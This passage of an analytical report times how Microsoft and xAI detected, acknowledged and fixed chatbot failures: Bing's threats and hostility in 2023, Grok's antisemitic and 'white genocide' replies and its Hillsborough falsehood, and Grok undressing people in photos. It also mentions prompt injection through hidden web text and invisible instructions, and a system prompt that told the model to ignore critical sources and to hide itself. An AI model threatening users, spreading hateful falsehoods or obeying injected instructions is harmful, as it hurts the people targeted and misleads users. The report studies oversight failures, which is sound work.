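Microsoft responded fairly quickly, measured from the *Avatar* argument. It responded publicly within three days of the first widely shared example and within about a day of the first newspaper story. The 84-day figure looks far worse, but nobody outside the company could have calculated it at the time, because the thread resurfaced only on 20 February, after Microsoft had acknowledged the hostility and capped the conversations.

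The thread shows that the behaviour existed in November and December, but it doesn't establish that users encountered an unacknowledged failure continuously for 84 days. The second user in the thread lost access in early January, and Microsoft hasn't said when the Indian test paused or ended. In the preview, users could encounter the failure for between three and eight days before Microsoft admitted it, and only people let in from the waitlist were affected.

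### What Microsoft admitted

The admission was a small part of a cheerful post. Microsoft first reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, and described the chat feature's ease of use as an early success. It then said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were not "in line with our designed tone". Microsoft suggested two causes. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend".

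The post counts as an acknowledgment because Microsoft conceded that its chatbot was producing replies it wasn't designed to produce. But Microsoft described the problem mildly. Users had posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them and demanded an apology. Microsoft mentioned none of this, so someone who read only the post might have thought the chatbot was just a little too informal.

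Microsoft's explanation about length fits Roose's conversation well but von Hagen's badly. The leaked prompt instructed the chatbot to introduce itself with "This is Bing" only at the beginning of a conversation, and its reply to von Hagen starts with those words. Assuming the chatbot followed its instructions, it threatened von Hagen in its first reply. It is less clear whether the explanation fits the *Avatar* argument. In Willison's excerpts, the chatbot complains about wasted time after about eight messages from the user, but Willison left some messages out.

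The second explanation, that the chatbot mirrored its users, would account for some of Gupta's experience. It doesn't account for the *Avatar* argument, in which the user stayed patient and at one point offered to help the chatbot see the mistake. Von Hagen asked a leading question, but politely, about whether protecting the chatbot's rules mattered more than not harming him. In his case and mirobin's, the provocation seems to have come largely from web pages about the leak that the chatbot found on its own.

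Willison suspected instead that Microsoft had taken a new OpenAI model, skipped the human feedback training used for ChatGPT, and relied on a system prompt to describe how the model should behave. In that training, people compared large numbers of ChatGPT's answers and picked the best, and the model learned to prefer answers of that kind. He based this guess on the leaked document and on the fact that ChatGPT had been public since November without producing anything comparable. If he was right, the hostility was a property of the model, and long sessions only gave it more opportunities to appear.

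Microsoft also assured users that most of them would not run into the problem, because it took a lot of prompting. Two days later, it wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even if that count includes the chatbot's replies, those conversations had at least 25 questions, well over the 15 at which Microsoft had said the trouble arose. By Microsoft's own account, then, at least about 1% of conversations were long enough to be at risk, and probably more, since the figure leaves out conversations of 15 to 24 questions. Most users may never have had one that long, but a preview in 169 countries must have produced many thousands of conversations, so even 1% of them would have given the problem many chances to occur.

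Ribas was more direct in a post on Tuesday 21 February, which Mollman quotes. Ribas wrote that the team needed to work on "preventing offensive and harmful content", but also repeated the phrase about a tone that Microsoft did not intend. If an acknowledgment must at least concede that the replies were offensive, the lag could be measured to this date instead, making it 14 days from launch, 9 from the *Avatar* argument and 90 from Gupta's complaint.

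### The turn caps as a fix

In the "first week" post, Microsoft was still considering mild remedies. It thought it might need a tool for restarting a conversation, and it was looking at ways to give users finer control over the chatbot's style. By 17 February it had limited users to 5 turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 per day. Roose's article had appeared in between, and The Washington Post had run a story on the 16th about the chatbot's erratic replies. Microsoft attributed the change to users' feedback and to the confusion caused by long sessions. The timing suggests that publicity also played a part, though engineers may have been preparing the caps before the 16th. By contrast, Microsoft had shut Tay down before the earliest dated press coverage.

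The caps worked by limiting how much conversation the model based its replies on. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so a few hostile replies make another more likely. Bing now prompted the user to start a new topic after five turns, and the previous conversation no longer influenced its replies.

The five-turn cap was a third of the length at which Microsoft had said the trouble began. Microsoft may have wanted a wide margin, or it may have known that replies went wrong earlier than its post implied. A cap on length could not have prevented a threat in the first reply. Bing also began to end the conversation when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, and Microsoft rewrote the system prompt so that the chatbot would stop when it disagreed with a user and would refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience.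 Bloomberg reported the refusals about feelings on 22 February, but von Hagen did not publish a copy of the revised instructions until May, so it is unclear whether these changes took effect on the 17th along with the caps.

Nobody has published counts of hostile replies before and after 17 February, so the evidence that the caps worked is mostly indirect. Users' complaints shifted from Bing threatening them to Bing being useless, and some accused Microsoft of having lobotomized it. Endicott reported in *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* that on 21 February Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, promised 100 per day soon, and planned to stop counting ordinary searches towards the total. By 2 June a session could run to 30 turns, twice the length that had supposedly confused the model, so Microsoft must by then have been relying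 on something other than the caps to control the tone.

Some users could still reach the old persona with special prompts. Cristiano Giardina built a website with hidden text that overrode Bing's instructions. In February 2024, users applied similar methods to make the product, by then renamed Copilot, threaten people and encourage suicide. Microsoft responded that people using the service as intended would not see such replies. According to one user's post, Microsoft removed the last setting that gave access to the underlying model on 6 August 2024, about 18 months after launch. The fix dated 17 February 2023 therefore sharply reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

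### "Literally zero negative feedback"

On Sunday 19 February Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, addressed why nobody had caught the problem earlier. He tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". A fuller version of the tweet, which a reader posted under Marcus's article, describes the hostility as a genuine surprise. His team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and what Microsoft calls responsible AI. Asked which markets, he said mostly India and Indonesia.

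The next day Ben Schmidt, a data-visualization specialist at Nomic, linked on Mastodon to Gupta's thread, which had been public for 89 days. Marcus wrote about it on Tuesday. By the time Matsakis published on Friday 24 February, Parakhin had acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

The thread shows only that a support representative saw the complaint and didn't understand it. Nothing in it shows that the complaint reached anyone with the power to delay the launch, and whether a complaint that never gets that far counts as detection depends on the definition. This evidence does not support The Decoder's conclusion that Microsoft had known about the chatbot's quirks and launched it anyway. Windows Central was more careful, writing that either Microsoft did not know how its chatbot behaved or it was negligent in releasing it. Parakhin's admission suggests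 that Microsoft did not know. The team had looked for problems by analysing feedback from the test, but its analysis evidently did not cover everything on the company's own forum.

Matsakis thought executives could be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but not for being surprised, since Tay and other chatbots had already shown how easily such systems go wrong when users provoke them. Microsoft also appears to have been warned in general terms. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft went ahead despite being told that it might take time to reduce "inaccurate and strange responses". That warning makes it harder to accept that the failure was unforeseeable, though it doesn't show that Microsoft knew about this particular failure.

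The preview also had an automatic safety check that sometimes deleted a reply after the user had begun to read it. Someone at Microsoft had therefore expected at least some objectionable output. The philosopher Seth Lazar filmed the chatbot making threats and then erasing them, and Nathan Edwards of The Verge started recording his screen after the check removed a confession to murdering a Microsoft developer. If Microsoft kept a record of these deletions, it could have seen the problem growing before any journalist called. Neither the "first week" post nor the notice about the caps gives a count of deletions.

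Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that problems like these "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Gupta's thread is consistent with this, since Gupta was a member of the public using the product. But it also shows that Microsoft had already done the kind of testing Scott was recommending, and that the testing had revealed the problem. The people preparing the launch did not receive that information.

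### Earlier models, or an early GPT-4?

When reporters asked about the Indian test, Microsoft's spokespeople said it had involved a chat feature "based on earlier models". If so, Gupta and Roose had used different systems, and the February launch could count as the release of a new one. Ribas had publicly mentioned testing in India and other smaller markets in the interview of 8 February, but Matsakis criticized the company for not disclosing what the test might have found.

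The statement describes the models Microsoft used when it began testing in late 2020, but doesn't specify which model was answering Indian users two years later. An unfinished version of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the February preview, would also have been an "earlier model" than the one Microsoft launched.

There is reporting that Microsoft did test GPT-4 in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, gave an account in 2024 that the NZ Herald carried. In 2022, Kokotajlo said, Microsoft had quietly begun testing a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did so without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up this joint body in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft denied the claim at the time, according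 to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

In March 2025, Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal returned to the subject in an account of why OpenAI's directors had briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. As *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes it, Altman had not told the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the joint board that reviewed such releases. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports that one independent director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

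None of this proves that Gupta was using GPT-4 on 23 November. *Sydney (Microsoft)* connects the two, but dates the GPT-4 test only to "the winter of 2022", and Kokotajlo gave no month. The chatbot's replies offer some evidence that he was. In December it told a user, "You are wrong, and I am right", and followed this with similar contrasts. In the *Avatar* argument it called the user wrong, confused and rude, and itself right, clear and polite. A shared model would explain the resemblance, but so might similar instructions given to two different models.

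The length of the lag depends on which model Gupta was talking to. If it was an early GPT-4, the February launch did not produce the failure, and there is a strong case for counting from the Indian release. The lag would then be at least 84 days, with no known upper limit, because Microsoft hasn't published when Indian users first got that version. If an older, unrelated model wrote those replies, Microsoft can reasonably argue for counting from 7 February, which gives a lag of eight days.

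## Grok's text failures, 2025 to 2026: changes to a chatbot already in public use

People had been using Grok for more than a year before the first of the four text failures described here, so each lag starts at the change that produced the failure, when the date of that change is known. xAI stated the hour of the changes it blamed for the May and July 2025 failures. In February 2025 an executive confirmed a change without dating it, and nobody has publicly identified a change behind the racist posts of March 2026.

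Times for 2025 are in Pacific Daylight Time (PDT), seven hours behind UTC, unless marked otherwise. Times for March 2026 are in GMT because the reports came from Britain.

| Moment | February 2025 | May 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Unknown | 14 May, about 3:15 am | Disputed: 7 July, about 11 pm, or up to several days earlier | Unknown |
| First report | 22 or 23 Feb | 14 May | By 6 July (antisemitic trope); 8 July (praise of Hitler) | By 8 March |
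| Viral spread | 23 Feb | 14 May | 6 or 8 July | 8 March |
| Awareness | By 23 Feb | By the afternoon of 14 May | Morning of 8 July | By 9 March |
| Acknowledgment | 23 Feb | 15 May, 6:08 pm | 8 July, about 4 pm | 9 March, by 6:13 pm |
| Fix | By the morning of 23 Feb | By the afternoon of 14 May | 8 July, 3:13 pm | Unknown |

### February 2025: an instruction to ignore some sources

Grok 3, the version current in February 2025, could show users its reasoning before it answered. Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, people asked it to name the biggest spreader of misinformation. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok wrote in its reasoning that it had instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". TechCrunch (2025) reproduced the behaviour once, but Grok was naming Trump again by the time TechCrunch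 published on Sunday morning.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed the change on X that Sunday. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump* (2025) quotes a Business Insider report in which Babuschkin blamed an employee who had "pushed the change without asking". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that Musk had played no part and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

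The report-to-acknowledgment lag was therefore under two days, and perhaps only hours. The Decoder (2025) updated an article twice on 23 February, first with the users' discovery and then with Babuschkin's confirmation. The acknowledgment lag is unknown because Babuschkin did not say when the employee made the change.

Users caught this failure because they could read the instruction. If Grok had shown only its answers, they would have seen a list that left out two names, which is weak evidence of tampering. Babuschkin cited the visible system prompt as a sign of xAI's openness. The Decoder objected that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident.

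### May 2025: 39 hours to an explanation

The May failure was much easier to notice because it could affect almost any question put to the @grok account. On Wednesday 14 May, users asked about a baseball player's salary, a video of a pig and the people sitting beside an actor at a basketball game, and Grok brought up South Africa each time. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave it a photograph from a dog show and got a paragraph on "white genocide". Golbeck told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that the replies made nearly identical points whatever the question, which suggested that someone had written the response into Grok's instructions.

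Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at The New York Times, was among those who drew attention to the replies that day, according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025). Rolling Stone and The Guardian published stories the same day. Toler later posted that X had fixed the problem and asked people to stop testing Grok in the thread.

The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) reported that by Wednesday afternoon Grok had stopped posting about the subject and most of the posts were gone. If the magazine, which is based in Washington, meant Eastern time, the replies had stopped by 3 pm PDT, at most about 12 hours after the change.

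xAI's explanation came on Thursday. Members of Congress linked to it in a letter to Musk on the U.S. Senate (2025) website, and the ID in the link decodes to 6:08 pm PDT on 15 May. The acknowledgment lag was thus 38 hours and 53 minutes, or an hour less if xAI's "PST" is taken literally. The Decoder, a German site, dates the same statement to 16 May, and in Germany it was indeed already past three in the morning.

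Users must have started complaining after the change and before the replies stopped, so xAI acknowledged the problem between 27 and 39 hours after the first complaints. xAI did not say when it first learned of the problem, but somebody there had removed the instruction by Wednesday afternoon, so the company knew by then and took at least 27 more hours to acknowledge it. CNBC reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman posted a sarcastic prediction on Thursday, before xAI's statement, that xAI would soon explain itself fully.

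Grok had meanwhile written to some users that its creators had instructed it to discuss "white genocide", but on Thursday morning it replied to CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. xAI's statement supported the first answer more than the second. A chatbot's replies about its own instructions are poor evidence of what those instructions are, and this report counts neither answer as an acknowledgment by xAI.

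xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of internal policy, but didn't name the person responsible. Gizmodo noted that the day before the change, Musk had shared a post about white crosses in South Africa that supposedly marked murdered white farmers, and Grok had corrected it. Gizmodo suspected Musk, or employees trying to please him, but acknowledged it had no proof.

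xAI promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing software code, where the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had circumvented the existing review.
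- It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to handle bad answers that automated systems had missed, so that it could "respond faster if all other measures fail".

Platformer welcomed the published prompts and said the monitoring team would be a rare investment by Musk in trust and safety if xAI followed through. It added that xAI had just missed its own deadline for a finished AI safety framework.

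Grok also wrote that month that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, a reply that doesn't neatly fit the company's account. The members of Congress took xAI's statement about the unauthorized change to cover this reply too. But the ID in their link to the reply decodes to a time of 7:01 am on Thursday 15 May, almost 28 hours after the change and well after the "white genocide" replies had stopped. Either Wednesday's fix left part of the change in place, or the Holocaust reply had a different cause.

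### July 2025: the sixteen hours in xAI's account

On Tuesday 8 July Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of the worst exchanges concerned a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had described children killed by flooding at a Christian summer camp in Texas as "future fascists". Grok commented on the Jewish surname, and when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), neo-Nazi accounts then goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape narratives.

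Grok posted all this in public, but its median reply on X gets only 44 impressions, according to the study *Asking Grok* (2026). The congressional letter mentions a neo-Nazi trope that Grok repeated more than 100 times in an hour.

| Time (PDT) | Event | Time since the code change |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 4 July, morning | Musk announces an improved Grok | About −3½ days |
| Sat 5 July | Grok replies about "subversive tropes" in Hollywood | −3 to −2 days |
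| Sun 6 July, 4:01 pm | xAI adds "politically incorrect" to the published prompt | −31 h |
| Mon 7 July, about 11 pm | Code change that xAI blames | 0 |
| Tue 8 July, morning | xAI sees bad replies (awareness) | 1 to 13 h |
| Tue 8 July, 3:13 pm | xAI disables @grok (fix) | 16 h 13 min |
| Tue 8 July, about 4 pm | First statement (acknowledgment) | About 17 h |
| Fri 11 July, late evening | Apology and explanation | About 4 days |

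The times of the code change, the first sighting and the shutdown come from a thread that xAI (2025) posted with its apology. xAI gave a more detailed account than Microsoft did for Tay or Sydney, including at least roughly when the company itself became aware of the problem.

xAI placed that moment only "on the morning of July 8". Counting from midnight, the time from change to awareness was between 1 and 13 hours, which leaves between 3.2 and 15.2 hours from awareness to shutdown. If "morning" meant 6 am to noon, as it usually would, the ranges narrow to 7 to 13 hours and 3.2 to 9.2 hours.

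The time xAI took to notice the replies and the time it then took to act add up to 16 hours and 13 minutes, so at least one of them lasted eight hours or more. If xAI noticed the replies at seven in the morning, it saw them reasonably quickly but left the bot running for another eight hours. If it noticed just before noon, it acted in a little over three hours, after missing the failure for nearly 13. By its own account, xAI began investigating immediately, so it spent at least three hours looking for the cause while Grok continued to post.

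xAI attributed the shutdown to "increased abusive usage", which resembles Microsoft's account of Tay. Tay's run was almost exactly as long, but whereas Microsoft acted before any dated press coverage, newspapers had been writing about Grok's new politics for two days by the time xAI did.

The shutdown may have come in stages. NPR noticed that Grok stopped replying in text and answered only with images, then stopped posting images too. At around 3 pm it was still replying in text, calling its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". This is consistent with xAI's account that text replies ended at 3:13 pm, though the images may have continued a little longer.

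### The first statement and the apology

The company's first statement appeared on the @grok account at about 7 pm Eastern (4 pm PDT), according to Czopek. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) is timestamped 6:08 pm PDT, so the statement appeared no later than that. The company therefore acknowledged the failure about 17 hours after the code change, and at most 19.2 hours after it.

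Grok posts from the same account, so a reader could have taken the statement for one of its replies. Czopek attributed it to Grok, while Bloomberg Government attributed it to xAI. It counts here as an acknowledgment because it was written in xAI's voice and announced measures that only xAI could take.

xAI's brief statement said that the company was "aware of recent posts made by Grok", was working to remove the "inappropriate" ones, and had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts it. PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025) reproduces the rest, in which xAI thanked X's millions of users for helping it to identify problems quickly. The phrase "since being made aware of the content" also suggests that outsiders reported the posts. In its later thread, xAI wrote instead that "we observed undesired responses". Both could be true if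 employees were reading users' complaints, but the second wording makes the company's monitoring look better.

On Wednesday 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easily manipulated. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI apologized late on Friday night for what it now called "horrific behavior". TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) dates the apology to Saturday 12 July. Both dates are right if xAI posted it between 9 pm and midnight Pacific time on Friday, when it was already Saturday in New York, which would be 94 to 97 hours after the code change. According to KEYT, xAI switched the @grok account back on as it published the explanation, so the bot had been off for about three days.

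### Old instructions in new code

xAI traced the failure to an update of the code "upstream" of the @grok bot, meaning software that prepares what the model receives before it writes a reply. The update brought a set of discarded instructions back into use and appended them to the bot's prompt. According to xAI, the language model itself had not changed, and other services that used it were unaffected.

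The company then looked for the lines responsible by ablation, which means removing part of a system to see whether a fault persists. To test a line of a prompt, engineers delete it, give the bot the same posts as before and compare the replies. If the hateful replies stop when the line is removed and return when it is restored, the line contributes to the fault. Engineers may need to remove several lines at once, because lines can have a combined effect. xAI reported "multiple ablations and experiments" but published no results from them.

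xAI blamed three of Grok's instructions. The first was to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response. The third was to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI argued that these lines together led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other instructions and to adopt the leanings of the posts it was answering. A user who opened with hate speech would get hate speech in return. Because Grok's replies appear in the same thread, each one could also have become part of the context for the next. Bing's long conversations had a similar weakness, though on X any user could add to the thread.

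The historian Angus Johnston called this explanation "easily falsified". In a Bluesky post quoted by TechCrunch, he wrote that Grok itself had started one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges. He said that nobody had posted anything bigoted in the thread beforehand, and that several users had pushed back without effect.

That example is evidence against the idea that Grok was merely copying its users. It is weaker evidence against the restored instructions as a cause, because the line about offending people could affect replies even in a thread with no bigotry. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also pointed out in *No Grok No* that users can put invisible instructions in messages to Grok, so a reply that looks spontaneous in a screenshot may not be. That doubt applies to this example and to many others that circulated that week.

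### Did the failure begin before 7 July?

On the morning of Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. He had earlier promised to retrain the chatbot, complaining that its training data contained too much garbage, and had asked X users for "divisive facts" to use.

The next day, Grok told a user that knowing about Hollywood's "anti-white stereotypes" and "subversive tropes" ruined the magic of films (Fast Company, 2025). When another user asked whether a particular group was responsible, Grok named Jewish executives. Ha (2025) reported this in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* on Sunday 6 July, more than a day before the code change.

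eWeek found a June post in which Grok attributed media content to various factors besides executives' religion and described claims of "Jewish control" as antisemitic. Grok's answers to such questions evidently changed between June and 5 July. Musk's announcement suggests that the improvement caused the change, though it may have gone live before he mentioned it.

A third possible starting point, between Musk's announcement and the code change, is an edit to Grok's published system prompt. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* dates the edit to 7:01 pm Eastern on Sunday 6 July. The new text told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Fortune (2025) quotes Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, who dated the change to Monday. The dates may differ because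 xAI published the prompt before putting it into use, so the time on GitHub is not necessarily when the new instructions took effect for users.

This edit can't explain the Hollywood reply of the day before, but it did affect Grok's answers. The New York Times put the same questions to Grok under different versions of the prompt. After the edit, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016, according to The Decoder's summary of the results. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from GitHub late on Tuesday 8 July, according to Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. The company may have suspected that line at first or removed it as a precaution.

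On 9 July, before xAI had revealed the restored instructions, Mowshowitz wrote that he did not believe the published line alone could have made Grok praise Hitler. He thought additional training of the model was a likelier explanation. He also reported that the failure seemed to affect only the public bot and not Grok's private chat. This supports xAI's account, because a fault in the model should have appeared in both places unless they used different versions of it.

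| Starting point | Hours to the first statement | Hours to the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's announcement, morning of 4 July | At least 100 | At least 99 |
| Edit of the published prompt, 6 July, 4:01 pm | About 48 | 47.2 |
| Code change, 7 July, about 11 pm | About 17 | 16.2 |

Which row applies depends on what counts as the failure. xAI's starting time is reasonable for Grok's praise of Hitler, which no report dates earlier than 8 July. If the failure is antisemitic replies in general, users had seen such replies and the press had covered them by 6 July. In that case, the later code change made an existing failure worse, and the delay should be measured from 5 July at the latest. Musk's announcement is the best available estimate of the starting time.

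The evidence fits at least two changes to Grok better than one. xAI may well be right about what made Grok so much worse on Monday night, but its explanation doesn't cover the failures over the weekend. xAI also chose the latest of the three starting points, which gives the shortest delay before acknowledgement.

### Faster than in May?

The promise of a round-the-clock team in May was a promise about speed, so July was an early test of it.

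| Interval (hours) | May | July, from the code change |
|---|---|---|
| Change to first statement | 38.9 | About 17 |
| Awareness to first statement | At least 27 | 4 to 10 |
| Change to fix | At most about 12 | 16.2 |
| Change to an explanation of the cause | 38.9 | 94 to 97 |

The July figure for awareness assumes that xAI noticed the replies between 6 am and noon. By these figures, xAI admitted the failure in less than half the time it took in May. But its first July statement gave no cause, while the May statement gave a cause and a list of remedies. xAI took more than twice as long to explain the July failure as the May one, perhaps because code that inserted old instructions was harder to trace than an edit to the prompt.

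The failure lasted longer in July than in May, even by xAI's account. Counting from the 6 July edit, xAI also took longer to acknowledge it, about 48 hours. The only clear improvement was that xAI spoke sooner after noticing a problem.

The change went live at about 11 pm, so a team working through the night should have had the best chance of catching it early. xAI wrote that it saw the bad replies in the morning. There may have been little to catch overnight if few people provoked such replies, but nobody outside the company can tell without hourly counts. xAI mentioned "technical staff" and user feedback when it described how it monitored Grok, but not the team it had promised in May.

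The July failure exposed gaps in the other two remedies. Requiring review of employees' prompt changes could miss a change to other code that altered the prompt as a side effect. Publishing the prompts didn't reveal the restored instructions. Willison searched the published version history and could not find the line about offending people who are politically correct. He concluded that xAI's manual publishing process was inadequate and suggested that the company update the public copy automatically with every change.

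Publication still allowed The Verge to report the "politically incorrect" instruction on 7 July, the day before Grok praised Hitler. It also provides one of the few recorded times in this incident that didn't come from xAI's own investigation.

The members of Congress asked Musk to say by 11 August which of the promised checks xAI had put in place, and whether its tests had shown any sign of antisemitism before the updates. xAI had by then described its usual procedure, in which it tests the model, connects it to @grok and tests the combination again, including with simulated types of X user. It didn't explain why this procedure had failed to catch the restored instructions. It promised new checks before release and further "observability systems", which show what a running system is doing.

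### March 2026: an investigation announced by a reporter

In early March 2026 users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments with nothing held back. Sky News analysed the public replies on Sunday 8 March and found that some disparaged Islam and Hinduism with profanities and racist abuse, while others mocked football disasters (Harris, 2026, *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*). Grok falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium crush, which led to the deaths of 97 fans, although new inquests had found in 2016 that the victims were unlawfully killed.

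Liverpool complained to X and tried to get a post removed. Sky Sports reported that Manchester United had also complained, about comments on the 1958 Munich air disaster. These are the earliest submitted complaints that can be dated even approximately. Their exact times have not been published, and other users may have objected sooner.

Reuters' *Elon Musk's X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot* (2026) attributed the news that X was investigating to Rob Harris of Sky News, who had said in a video that X and its safety teams were urgently looking into the matter. Neither X nor xAI had responded to Reuters. *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts' regarding Hillsborough* (Vurley, 2026) reported the investigation at 2:09 pm, so X had apparently told Sky about it by then. A company's private remark to a reporter is evidence that it knew of the problem, but without a quotation or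 a named official, the remark is weak evidence of when the company acknowledged it.

The next day, Monday 9 March, members of the British Parliament's foreign affairs committee questioned Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, about the posts at a hearing. According to Particle.news' summary, *X Investigates Grok After Offensive Posts on Hillsborough and Munich*, he answered that X had taken action on posts and that its engineers were investigating how to prevent more of them. Carroll's (2026) story on the hearing, *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*, was stamped 6:13 pm, 28 hours after Vurley's. xAI had bought X the previous year, so Fernández was speaking for part of the same company, but only because the committee had asked. Neither Carroll's story nor the Particle.news summary mentions a statement from xAI itself.

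The government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible", and ministers warned of enforcement under the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful material online. Grok's image editing had already caused controversy in Britain two months earlier. X removed some of the posts, but others stayed up at first. Removing old posts doesn't stop a chatbot from writing new ones, and X didn't say when Grok began to refuse such requests, so the time to a fix can't be measured.

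There may not have been a new release either. Grok was answering people who had explicitly asked it to be vulgar, whereas in May it had raised "white genocide" with people who asked about baseball. The false claim about Hillsborough was still a failure, because a user who asks for vulgarity hasn't asked for a falsehood. But Grok might have answered the same requests in the same way weeks or months earlier, if anyone had made them. In that case the failure began with the first version of Grok that allowed such replies, and was discovered only when users started asking for them.

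## Grok's image editing, December 2025 to January 2026: known in public, slow to stop

In the last days of 2025, large numbers of people on X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. Most of the people in the photographs were women, and some were children. The @grok account posted the results publicly, usually in replies to other people's posts, where the company could see them as easily as anyone else. The company first addressed the matter on 3 January 2026 but did not announce a technical restriction for all users until 14 January. Because the images were public, researchers could estimate how many Grok produced in between.

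Dates below are American, and hours are in Pacific Standard Time (PST), eight hours behind UTC.

### From the editing feature to the restrictions

Musk announced on 24 December that X users could edit images and videos with Grok, according to the timeline in Harrison Dupré's *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (2026). Users could alter pictures other people had posted, without those people's permission or knowledge. Holyrood, reporting on research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, dates the launch to 29 December. The dates may differ because Musk announced the feature before everyone had it.

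Some users had obtained such images earlier. Harrison Dupré cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day, which found that a growing number of users succeeded between 20 and 22 December. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind nonconsensual intimate images, cites Emanuel Maiberg's May 2025 report in 404 Media that Grok would publicly undress women on X.

If Grok was already undressing people in images in May, the December update only made this easier, and the acknowledgment lag for that behavior is at least 217 days. For the mass abuse that began in late December, the lag is better counted from the release of the editing feature, which makes it ten days.

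xAI had also been warned in August 2025, the month it introduced a "spicy" mode for adult content. Civil society and child safety groups wrote to tell the company that it was one small step away from a torrent of nonconsensual deepfakes, according to a Reuters report summarized in Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X* (2026). The groups were warning about what might happen, not reporting abuse already under way, but xAI could hardly call the abuse unforeseeable after that letter.

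Demand rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about fourteen times as many.

By Friday 2 January the story had reached a mass audience. Reuters was documenting cases, French prosecutors promised to investigate, and India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on its action against obscene content. Musk responded to the trend that day with a laughing emoji. When Reuters asked about reports of sexualized images of children, xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies". The Indian order means the company knew of the problem by 2 January at the latest. Musk had evidently noticed the image-editing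 trend by 31 December, though the edited picture he shared was of himself.

On Saturday 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The post's ID, taken from a link to it, gives the time as 7:34 am PST. X Safety, the company's account for safety announcements, repeated the warning later that day, when it was already 4 January in Europe. It added that X removes illegal content, including child sexual abuse material, and suspends the accounts responsible. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that X Safety's post contained no apology for how Grok worked. Grok had already generated an apology about an image from 28 December, but xAI said that Grok's replies were not official statements.

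| Moment | Date | Days since the feature was announced |
|---|---|---|
| Musk announces the editing feature (release) | 24 Dec | 0 |
| Complaints begin to accumulate (first report) | About 28 Dec | 4 |
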